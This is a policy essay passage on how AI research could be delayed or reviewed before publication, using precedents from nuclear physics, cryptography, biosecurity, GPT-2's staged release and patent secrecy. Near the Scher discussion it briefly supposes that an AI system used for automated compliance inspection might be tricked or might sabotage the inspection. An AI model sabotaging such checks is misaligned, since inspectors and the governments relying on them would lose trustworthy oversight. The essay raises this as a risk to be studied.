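A second attempt lasted longer. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of neptunium, element 93, and British scientists protested that publishing it might help Germany. That year the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to handle sensitive papers. American journals agreed to send it such papers, and authors agreed to delay publication. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their first letter on plutonium, element 94, on 28 January 1941. The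 *Physical Review* published it in April 1946 with its original date and a note that the authors had withheld it voluntarily. Seaborg and his colleagues kept their credit, and he shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with McMillan.

The effect on rivals varied from paper to paper. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could absorb neutrons and turn into a new element fit for a chain reaction, but held it back. By July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had proposed much the same route in a secret German report, although he expected the useful element to be element 93. Withholding Enrico Fermi's measurements, which showed that pure graphite would work in a reactor, may have achieved more. In 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, concluded from flawed measurements that graphite wouldn't work, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water. Historians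 disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered.

The halt in publication also suggested that the research had become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained far more than the journals would have printed.

This embargo lasted about five years, and for most of that time the small community it covered was at war with the people it was meant to delay. Many of the physicists who could have used the papers joined the bomb project and could read them there. An embargo on AI methods would cover tens of thousands of people, most of whom have no secret project where they could read the withheld papers.

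### The 90-day deadline for software flaws

The best-developed conditional embargo comes from computer security. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw after reporting it to them. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway, although it may allow 14 more days if a fix is nearly ready. Since 2021, the team has waited another 30 days to publish when a vendor meets the deadline, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to fix it. The public report names the researchers, so they still get credit.

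In a 2022 review of its own record, Project Zero found that vendors had fixed 93.4 percent of the 376 flaws it had reported under the deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. The team had no control group, so other causes may explain part of the improvement, but a deadline gives vendors a strong reason to hurry because they know the flaw will become public.

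An AI embargo could copy the fixed final date and the use of an outside party to start the countdown. It would work best for papers about a flaw, such as a way to strip the safeguards from a model that a company hosts, because the company can change its system within weeks. A more efficient optimizer has no vendor to notify. Unless regulators have something to adjust in response, such as a compute cap, a conditional embargo on it would add paperwork without any benefit over a fixed one.

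### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI decided when to release each larger version after looking for misuse and consulting outside researchers.

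Two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size on 22 August, 189 days into the delay. They estimated that it took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) reported that the company had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model. That could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was small, and nothing in the record shows which. OpenAI used the time for research on detecting machine-written text.

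OpenAI embargoed the trained GPT-2 model but published a paper on the method on the first day. The Brown replication therefore shows how long capable outsiders needed when they had the paper but lacked OpenAI's data, training code and full model. It doesn't show how long they would have needed without the paper. A future developer that wants to delay the spread of a method will have to hold back the paper, which OpenAI chose not to do.

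### Embargoes that companies impose on themselves

In 2023 Google decided that its AI researchers would publish papers only after the company had used the findings in products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post, attributes the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The policy is a conditional embargo whose condition is commercial use, and it does not require Google to check whether a safeguard is ready before publishing.

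On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the embargo applied to work the company considered strategic, and quotes a researcher there: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind barred some papers from publication completely.

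The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so these are insiders' accounts, not a published policy. Some of what they described has little to do with dangerous methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A safety embargo would have no reason to cover the unflattering results, though it might cover the weaknesses until OpenAI had fixed them.

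Companies also give safety reasons. In a 2023 interview with The Verge, quoted by Fox Business, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called it a mistake to share powerful AI openly. But he also said that competition was then the more important reason for secrecy and that safety would matter more later. Anthropic's practice comes closer to what a safety rule would require, though the company gave competition as its reason. It publishes its safety research and keeps its findings on capabilities to itself, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*.

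Withholding a paper delays a rival by the same amount whatever the motive, but the motive affects which papers a company withholds and for how long. A company protecting its products will withhold a useful method for as long as the method has commercial value, with no need to set an end date, and it may publish a dangerous method that it doesn't plan to sell. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as among the company's most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic doesn't let its staff share model architectures even with METR, an outside evaluator to which it has given wide access.

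This limits what a compulsory embargo could add. If Google already waits six months, a six-month rule that runs from the same date would not delay its papers any further. The rule would mainly affect universities and the companies that still publish promptly. In the United States, these groups seldom have the most advanced methods.

### OpenAI's mathematical results

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 concerned a different reason for delay, checking a result first. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI released it with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. The company also claimed that month to have solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but didn't say which. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers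 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, after mathematicians complained. Guidelines from an advisory group of mathematicians called for prompt release through academic channels, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

On 26 October OpenAI announced further results, which it released in three ways, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It published the mathematics for anyone to study. It also published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard some computing problems are, and asked a group of experts to explain it. It sent the physics only to a committee of five physicists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the physics included a 1,147-page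 proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, makes mathematical sense. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

According to OpenAI's announcement, which Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its models had written the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September, and the company waited until it had finished the Lean version on 16 October. Woit, who writes about physics on a Columbia University website, reports that the advisory group of mathematicians called for immediate release. On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that it gave no reason for withholding the text. Woit writes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other groups were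 using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code. The committee released the rest later that month. It defended the delay but acknowledged the controversy in a statement that Woit discusses in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

Woit mainly objects that OpenAI announced the result while nobody outside could challenge it. He argues that the proof falls well short of what the official problem requires and calls OpenAI's description misleading. The committee judged that the proof solves the first half of the problem, and Mint reports that Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, called it a "very important milestone". Specialists couldn't argue about the details until the code came out, more than two weeks after the headlines. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes proof was open from the start, and by 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had found that its Lean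 code did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen considers the mismatch unlikely to be fatal.

There are good arguments for some delay. In an open letter reported in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians complained that laboratories rush to announce solutions, without time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. But they were asking for a delay before the announcement. An embargo that lets a company announce a result and withhold the evidence is worse for science than one that withholds both. It also does less to slow a rival, because a rival can learn from the claim where to look.

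The Navier–Stokes proof gives some idea of how quickly that can happen. In a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour about two other researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and had a verified proof by 6 September. It says it then offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI denies having accessed their user data. A sealed deposit would have let the pair prove what they had and when, but it couldn't have stopped OpenAI from starting. The six-day figure comes from OpenAI itself. A rival would normally take longer to reproduce a training method from a rumour, because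 that can require large training experiments and a proof doesn't.

Letting a few people read a result early also gives them an advantage. In *Getting Access*, Woit objects that the physicists kept the proofs for their own use, and says some academics at a workshop feared that the laboratories would take their ideas and develop them with better models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company should not withhold major scientific discoveries. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that he was also asked whether the company had more unpublished ones, and said that of course it did.

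### What delay costs other scientists

The best measurement of the harm from delaying publication comes from genetics. Around 2000, the company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera let academics look at its data but restricted redistribution, and companies that wanted to make products from the data had to negotiate a licence. Its control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene and put the result in the public domain. The public project had done this for every gene by the end of 2003, so Celera's control lasted at most two years after its 2001 publication.

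In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared about 1,700 genes that Celera had controlled with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. She counted later publications and diagnostic tests based on each gene. The public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first, which could skew the comparison, so she checked that the two groups had looked alike beforehand. She also followed individual genes through the years before and after Celera lost control of them.

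Both analyses suggested that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Work on a gene increased once its sequence was free, but in 2009, at least five years after the last restriction ended, the formerly controlled genes still lagged behind the others. A plausible reason is that research on a gene leads to more research on the same gene. Scientists who started on a free gene in 2001 had tools, data and students invested in it by 2003 and little reason to switch to another.

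AI methods differ from genes in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. Academics could see Celera's sequences but would see nothing of an embargoed method, which suggests a larger loss. In a 2019 study, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that gene patents, which disclose what they cover, had no measurable effect on later research. Access to the information, which an embargo removes, may therefore matter more than who owns it.

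However, the 20 to 30 percent is the difference between two groups of genes, not the loss to genetics as a whole, since some scientists who avoided Celera's genes will have done equally good work on others. Similarly, a biologist without the newest optimizer can use last year's and get most of the same results. AI methods go out of date faster than genes do, so a method that arrives six months late may lose much of its value to her, but she will soon have a newer one to try.

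Some delayed methods are far more useful to outsiders than to the people who found them. Albergotti gives the example of a simplified processor design that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside because the company had no business use for it. Researchers at Berkeley learned of the design five years later and developed it with public money, and nearly every smartphone now has a processor of that kind. A company deciding how long to hold a paper would have little reason to consider how outsiders might use it, and an official judging the paper by its danger might not think of those uses either.

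## Review boards that examine papers before publication

A review board reads each paper before publication, so it could in principle release nearly all of them quickly and hold back only the few worth restricting, whereas an embargo treats every paper it covers alike. This works only if the board can recognise those few and sees them before everyone else does.

### One paper's path through a board

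Suppose the law requires authors to submit some papers to a board, and a university group that models proteins invents an optimizer that halves the computation its training runs need.

The group first has to work out whether the law covers its paper. If the law covers only large AI companies, the group can publish at once. If it covers any general training method with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5, the group has to submit the paper for review and can't post it online while it waits. Because authors apply the rule themselves, it should rest on something they can measure. If the rule covered "research that might advance superintelligence", whether a paper was submitted would depend on how cautious its authors were.

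Two or three specialists then read the paper. They need to know how companies train large models, and most people with that knowledge work for a company that would like to use the optimizer. So the board needs strict rules on conflicts of interest. It also needs a reader from outside AI who can judge what the method would do for other sciences.

A review board needs a test for deciding whether a paper should be published. Springer's policy on dual-use research (research that can serve both good and harmful ends), *Dual Use Research of Concern*, is to decline a paper when the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit. A board for AI methods could make this test more specific by asking how much computation the method saves on general models, whether the saving grows with scale, who else would use the method, and how soon rivals would find it anyway.

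The board can now let the group publish, ask for edits, delay the paper or withhold it. Editing is awkward for papers about methods, even though it sounds like the gentlest restriction. In 2003, 32 journal editors called for security review of manuscripts and asked that papers include enough detail for others to verify the work but no dangerous information, according to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. For an optimizer, the detail readers need to check the result is the method itself. The board could let the group publish its protein results and hold back the optimizer for six months, but nobody could reproduce the results during that time.

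Time limits on review have a precedent in cryptography. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, gave a grant to Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reprints the grant's terms. Adleman had to hold back any result that might need classification while the government reviewed it, but he could publish if the government had not responded within sixty days.

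Under the sixty-day limit, a paper may be published if the board hasn't answered in time, so an overworked board will let dangerous papers through. If the board has enough readers to meet the limit, this is still better than treating silence as refusal, which would let a board suppress a paper by never answering.

If the group disagrees with a ruling, it should be able to appeal to people who didn't make it. The cryptography scheme described below had a five-member appeals committee. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had raised the objection, appointed two members and the President's science adviser appointed three, so the agency's appointees couldn't outvote the others.

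### Laboratory, conference or state

A laboratory can review a paper before anyone outside sees it, and its own staff understand the work best. But its incentives are poor. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, notes that researchers need publications for their careers, while companies may keep harmless work secret for commercial advantage or out of excessive caution. It also warns that researchers will avoid a cumbersome review process, that talented young scientists may choose employers without one, and that small organisations may not be able to afford one.

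Conferences and journals are more independent, but they usually see a paper too late. AI researchers commonly post a preprint, a complete version of the paper on a public server, on or before the day they submit it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, then takes about four months to decide. If it rejects a paper as dangerous, anyone who wanted the method could already have it. Review could slow the spread of a method only if authors had to wait for the conference's decision before posting, or if preprint servers screened papers themselves. Microbiologists have the same problem. *Preprinting Microbiology* argued in 2017 that preprint servers needed screening like that of journals. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, still describe the servers as a way around stricter journal review.

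A state can compel authors to delay publication, within constitutional limits. Its intelligence agencies may also know whether a foreign rival already has the method, which no journal editor can find out. But a state's orders don't bind authors abroad, and it would have to compete for reviewers with AI companies that pay far more. Laboratories could sensibly check every paper against a published list of questions and send only the doubtful ones to a state board.

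Partnership on AI proposed something milder in its 2021 white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its likely consequences.
- Research leaders should consider consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

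None of these would stop a paper. They rely on authors to notice the danger, and NeurIPS had just tested how well authors do that by requiring every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact, harms as well as benefits. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample and found that the statements varied widely in specificity and in whether they dealt with society or only with technical matters. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all of that year's papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

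NeurIPS replaced its impact statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors report on the checklist whether they have discussed potential harms, but under its guidance they needn't mention that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help someone train a deepfake generator faster. The guidance therefore excuses authors from discussing such harms in the kind of paper that a ban on AI algorithms would cover. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see nothing in particular to discuss can use a stock sentence.

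Some authors assess the risks of publishing their own work. In the impact statement of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper for an ICML workshop, Scher (2026) acknowledges that governments could misuse his proposals and that rule-breakers could learn from them, but judges that the paper adds little to either risk. He may well be right, but an author who has finished a paper is unlikely to conclude that it should not be published.

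### Registering the plan as well as the paper

Scher's paper is about how countries that had agreed to restrict AI research could check that others were complying. Two of the 28 mechanisms it lists are forms of review. Both would apply to "high-risk" organisations and researchers, meaning those whose lawful work is close to banned research or who have the skill and resources to do banned research.

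Under the first option, researchers would register their plans with the body that verifies the agreement before starting work. Software could clear most plans quickly. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent people from breaking the rules by accident. It would also remove an excuse, because anyone who does banned research either had a plan wrongly approved or bypassed the authorities, which is an obvious violation.

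Under the second approach, the same people would submit their results before publishing them, and the authorities would check that the work wasn't banned. Scher notes that computer scientists often work in public code repositories and would have to stop doing so for high-risk topics. Anyone watching such a repository can copy a method before its inventors start writing the paper.

In contrast to what the protein group went through, Scher's reviewers would compare a paper with a legal definition and wouldn't weigh its benefits. That makes their job simpler if the definition is clear, but Scher leaves open which research the definition should cover.

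He also acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what a piece of research will lead to. This is harder with a plan than with a finished paper, because there are no results to look at. He informally ranks twelve mechanisms for monitoring declared organisations by priority, and registration and review come seventh and eighth. First is automated code review, in which an AI system reads an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only whether it has found something banned. Inspectors would have to be sure that the right check ran every time. They would also have to trust an AI system that might lack the skill, be tricked or even sabotage the inspection. None of these mechanisms would catch a secret project, whose members would have no reason to register anything.

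*Article IX* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries that would count as restricted research, and to share the reports with the treaty's Research Controls division. The protein group would have to report the optimizer as soon as it saw what the optimizer could do, without waiting to write a paper.

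The reporting provision is useful, but the national agency that receives the reports would also punish researchers for doing restricted work, and the article offers no immunity to those who come forward. A scientist who can't prove that a discovery was accidental might delete the files instead of reporting it. A promise not to prosecute anyone who reports within, say, thirty days would fix most of this problem. Sharing the reports is a harder problem, because an international division would let foreign officials see methods that the agreement is supposed to keep from spreading.

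### Cryptography papers at the NSA

The longest trial of pre-publication review in a field close to AI arose from a dispute over encryption research. In the 1970s American academics started to publish strong encryption methods, and the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that other governments would adopt them. According to The Encryption Compendium, the agency asked Congress for a law to limit such publications and didn't get one. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a nine-person study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

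The group rejected compulsory review. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. They recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could, but authors could ignore the reply. One member, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, dissented because he thought a voluntary system might be the first step to a compulsory one.

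He had some reason to worry. Bobby Inman ran the NSA until 1981 and then became deputy director of the CIA. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), a television news programme, reported that Inman twice told scientists in early 1982 that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it themselves.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the agency had received about 200 papers by 1984 and challenged nine. Their authors modified six of the nine and withdrew three. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93 percent. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the scheme still in operation and saw no lasting chilling effect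 on academic research.

More than nine papers in ten went through unchanged, which is a good record for authors. The scheme's benefit to the NSA is less clear. The papers the agency had most reason to fear were already public, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and the inventors of RSA had followed within two years. The agency also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, partly because journals received each paper at the same time as the NSA's reviewers.

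Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption that could run in ordinary software. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, although the agency said it had no record of a review. A colleague who had read the draft passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites over a computer network. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), Gilmore couldn't face criminal charges for this and Xerox didn't plan to sue. Gilmore pointed out in his post that the officials had no legal power to stop people who followed the published rules.

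The scheme probably faded after 1996 because the conditions that supported it had gone. In 1982 the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and it produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA could tell which papers mattered because it used cryptography itself, and Wallerstein doubted that the government could judge papers as well in other fields. By the late 1990s, companies were selling encryption, cryptographers worked in many countries, and an author could send a paper to all of them over the internet before an agency began to review it. AI research is already as commercial, international and quick to circulate, and it produces about two hundred times as many papers.

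### Biosecurity screening at journals

Biology journals are closer to AI in scale, and some have screened papers for two decades. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe the process at the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words, including the names of germs and toxins on a federal list. People also assess it using a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief looks at the paper and can send it to a committee that includes current and former members of the government's biosecurity advisory board.

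The society's journals have never rejected or edited a paper over such concerns, although they have published some with an accompanying editorial. Other journals seem to act similarly. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that editors and advisers eventually approved the papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, H5N1 influenza and the synthesis of horsepox. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that editors have nearly always published papers in full, and have usually asked only for more information about safety precautions. But *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several occasions on which an editor persuaded authors to remove or change details.

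Many journals have little experience with dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 life-science journals and received 155 replies. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that about twelve of these journals (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and about nine (5.8 percent) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy would mean using two kinds of peer review.

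A refusal rate near zero could mean that dangerous papers are very rare, that authors remove dangerous details before submitting, or that editors won't refuse a good paper. The third probably explains much of it. By the time an editor sees a manuscript, the experiments are over, colleagues have heard the results at conferences, and the authors can submit to another journal. An editor's job is also to judge whether research is worth publishing, and a paper that worries a biosecurity committee is often important.

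### Screening 20,000 papers

A board for AI would need software to do most of the reading. Sharma and colleagues tried this on 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 and scored each on 17 signs of danger, from 0 to 5. It did this three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any sign.

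The model could tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Preprints that the keyword filter had excluded scored almost zero. But its scores for individual papers were unreliable. Agreement between GPT-4.1's three readings was below 0.80 for all 17 signs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual standard for reliable conclusions. A second model gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so a board with a fixed cutoff of 3 could flag a very different set of papers if it changed models. Nobody has checked the flags against human judgement on a large scale, so the number of correct ones is unknown.

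Even a much better screen would flag mostly harmless papers if few submissions contained a capability-relevant method. Suppose that 1 percent of 20,000 papers, roughly the number NeurIPS receives in a year, contain one. A screen that catches 90 percent of these 200 papers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would find 180 and miss 20. It would also flag 990 of the 19,800 harmless papers, so only about 15 percent of the 1,170 papers sent to the board would contain a capability-relevant method.

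When only 1 percent of papers are relevant, most of the screen's flags can be mistakes even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless ones. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 harmless papers.

A narrower trigger helps more than better software. Suppose authors must submit a paper only if they claim a large saving on general-purpose models, and this brings in 2,000 papers, including 160 of the 200 relevant ones. The trigger could instead be the amount of computation used in the research. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. A trigger set at that level would therefore miss around half of the relevant papers. The table assumes that it brings in 1,000 papers in all and that the same screen is used on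 all submissions.

| Who must submit | Papers submitted | Relevant papers caught | Harmless papers flagged | Correct flags | Relevant papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | 180 | 990 | 15% | 20 |
| Authors claiming a large saving on general models | 2,000 | 144 | 92 | 61% | 56 |
| Authors using over 10^21 FLOP | 1,000 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 110 |

If three specialists each spend half a day on every flagged paper, the first rule requires about eight full-time readers and the second fewer than two. If those readers judge nine papers in ten correctly, the board restricts 162 relevant papers and 99 harmless ones under the first rule, and about 130 relevant papers and 9 harmless ones under the second. The second rule's trade-off is worthwhile if the additional relevant papers it misses are ordinary ones.

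Review boards may not catch the most important papers. Reviewers learn to recognise methods that resemble known ones, so they are most likely to miss a major discovery that is really new. A rule that selects papers by the efficiency gains they claim also exempts every small improvement, even though many small improvements can add up to a large one.

Choosing the right keyword won't give a board a narrow trigger either. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) summarises a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, which found that only 15 of roughly 20,000 biomedical papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. The article also notes that most dangerous research doesn't use the phrase. "Efficient training" would probably work no better as a keyword for AI papers.

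### Bad predictions, thieves and cautious officials

Even specialists may be unable to predict what a method will do. Scher cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and badly in large ones. A method can also turn out to do more than its first tests suggest. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so a board could reasonably have taken it for a better translation system and approved it.

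A board can ask authors for results at several model sizes, to see whether the method's saving grows or shrinks with size. That would screen out many methods that don't matter, but a university group may not be able to pay for the larger runs, so the board would need its own chips. The board can also delay a paper when it is unsure. If it withholds a paper for six months and the method turns out to be useless, it has done limited harm, whereas it can't take back a paper it should have stopped. But this reasoning applies to every paper whose effect is uncertain, so a board that follows it consistently will delay most of them.

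A board also collects the most dangerous papers in one place, where they could be stolen together. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal to screen biology papers, describes this risk as manageable. For AI, the best protection is to collect less. Readers could visit the laboratory instead of taking copies away, and the board could keep only its ruling and a hash of each paper. The automated checks that Scher describes could also run on the laboratory's own computers and report only the result. None of these measures would stop a reader who disagrees with the ruling from releasing the paper, and a reader did release the Xerox paper.

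A board's decision to withhold a paper can itself reveal what the paper found. If rivals hear that a board has withheld a paper on optimizers, they learn that somebody has found a good one, much as they learned from o1's announcement that reinforcement learning worked. The board should therefore keep individual rulings secret and publish only yearly totals.

Review boards are likely to become steadily more cautious, because a member who approves a paper that later helps someone build a dangerous system will be blamed, while hardly anyone will find out if that member blocks a harmless one. Reviewers in cryptography and biology have approved nearly everything, but I don't find that very reassuring. Journals need papers to publish, and the NSA had to keep the goodwill of authors who could ignore it. A state board with compulsory powers would have neither reason to approve papers.

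Some rules would discourage a review board from restricting too many papers. The board should have to give written reasons for each restriction, and each restriction should expire after a year unless the board renews it. A stricter rule would cap the number of papers the board may withhold at any time, perhaps at 100. Once it reached the cap, the board would have to rank papers by danger and release an old one whenever it wanted to withhold a new one. Releasing the old paper would often do little harm, because AI methods go out of date quickly.

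## Legal powers to restrict part of a field

A review board can order authors to hold back a paper only if a law lets it. The US government already has three powers over technical information that private people produce. It can treat nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, order inventors to keep patent applications secret, and require a licence to export technology. None of these powers would stop the protein group from posting its optimizer paper tomorrow, but they suggest what a narrow AI law could look like, what burdens it would impose, and how American courts might treat it.

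### Nuclear designs that are secret from the start

Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't classify what a university or company discovers on its own. Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954, defines *Restricted Data* as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on using that material to produce energy. Information stays in this category until the government removes it.

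Lawyers call Restricted Data "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government doesn't have to show that an official ever classified the information or that anyone leaked it. A physicist who works out a nuclear bomb design on her own has created Restricted Data. She commits a crime if she passes it on with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a court to stop her first.

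Supporters of a ban on AI algorithm research see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. The notes to *Restricted Research*, the treaty article on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cite both the Act and patent secrecy orders. But the Act doesn't cover training methods, so Congress would have to pass a new law defining a category of restricted AI data. That would be harder than it was for bombs. In 1946 the government had just run nearly all of the country's bomb research and knew who had done it, while AI methods come from thousands of private groups. Someone designing a bomb also generally knows it, but someone developing an optimizer may not know whether it will be used to train a chatbot or a protein model.

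### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can appeal and ask for compensation. Anyone who breaks an order risks two years in prison.

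The government uses this power sparingly. It issued 1,171 new orders between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications the office received (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*).

Some of the orders have gone to academics. George Davida, who later dissented from the study group on cryptography papers, received one in 1978 for an encryption device he had designed at the University of Wisconsin. The government lifted it within two months after he and his university protested.

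The power covers only inventions in patent applications, so the protein group could avoid it by not applying for a patent. Even when researchers apply, the government may have little time to act before they publish. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017 and posted the paper on 12 June, so an agency would have had 20 days to recognize that a method for translating text mattered to national security.

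### What wartime secrecy orders cost

The best measurement of the harm from selective secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25. The fields affected included radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. In some of these fields, the orders covered more than half of a year's applications.

The procedure favoured secrecy. Staff from four agencies examined each application that a patent examiner referred to them, and one agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. All four had to agree before the patent office would lift it, which could take two to six months, and the inventor could not appeal. An official at the time admitted to a natural tendency to play it safe. An AI law could reverse this by making orders harder to impose than to lift.

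Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government records. He couldn't simply compare them with other patents, because officials had chosen the more important inventions. Patents that had been secret received more than 1.5 times as many citations from later patents as the typical patent of the same class and year. This is mildly encouraging evidence that a board could pick out important papers, though wartime officials had a clearer idea of what they were looking for.

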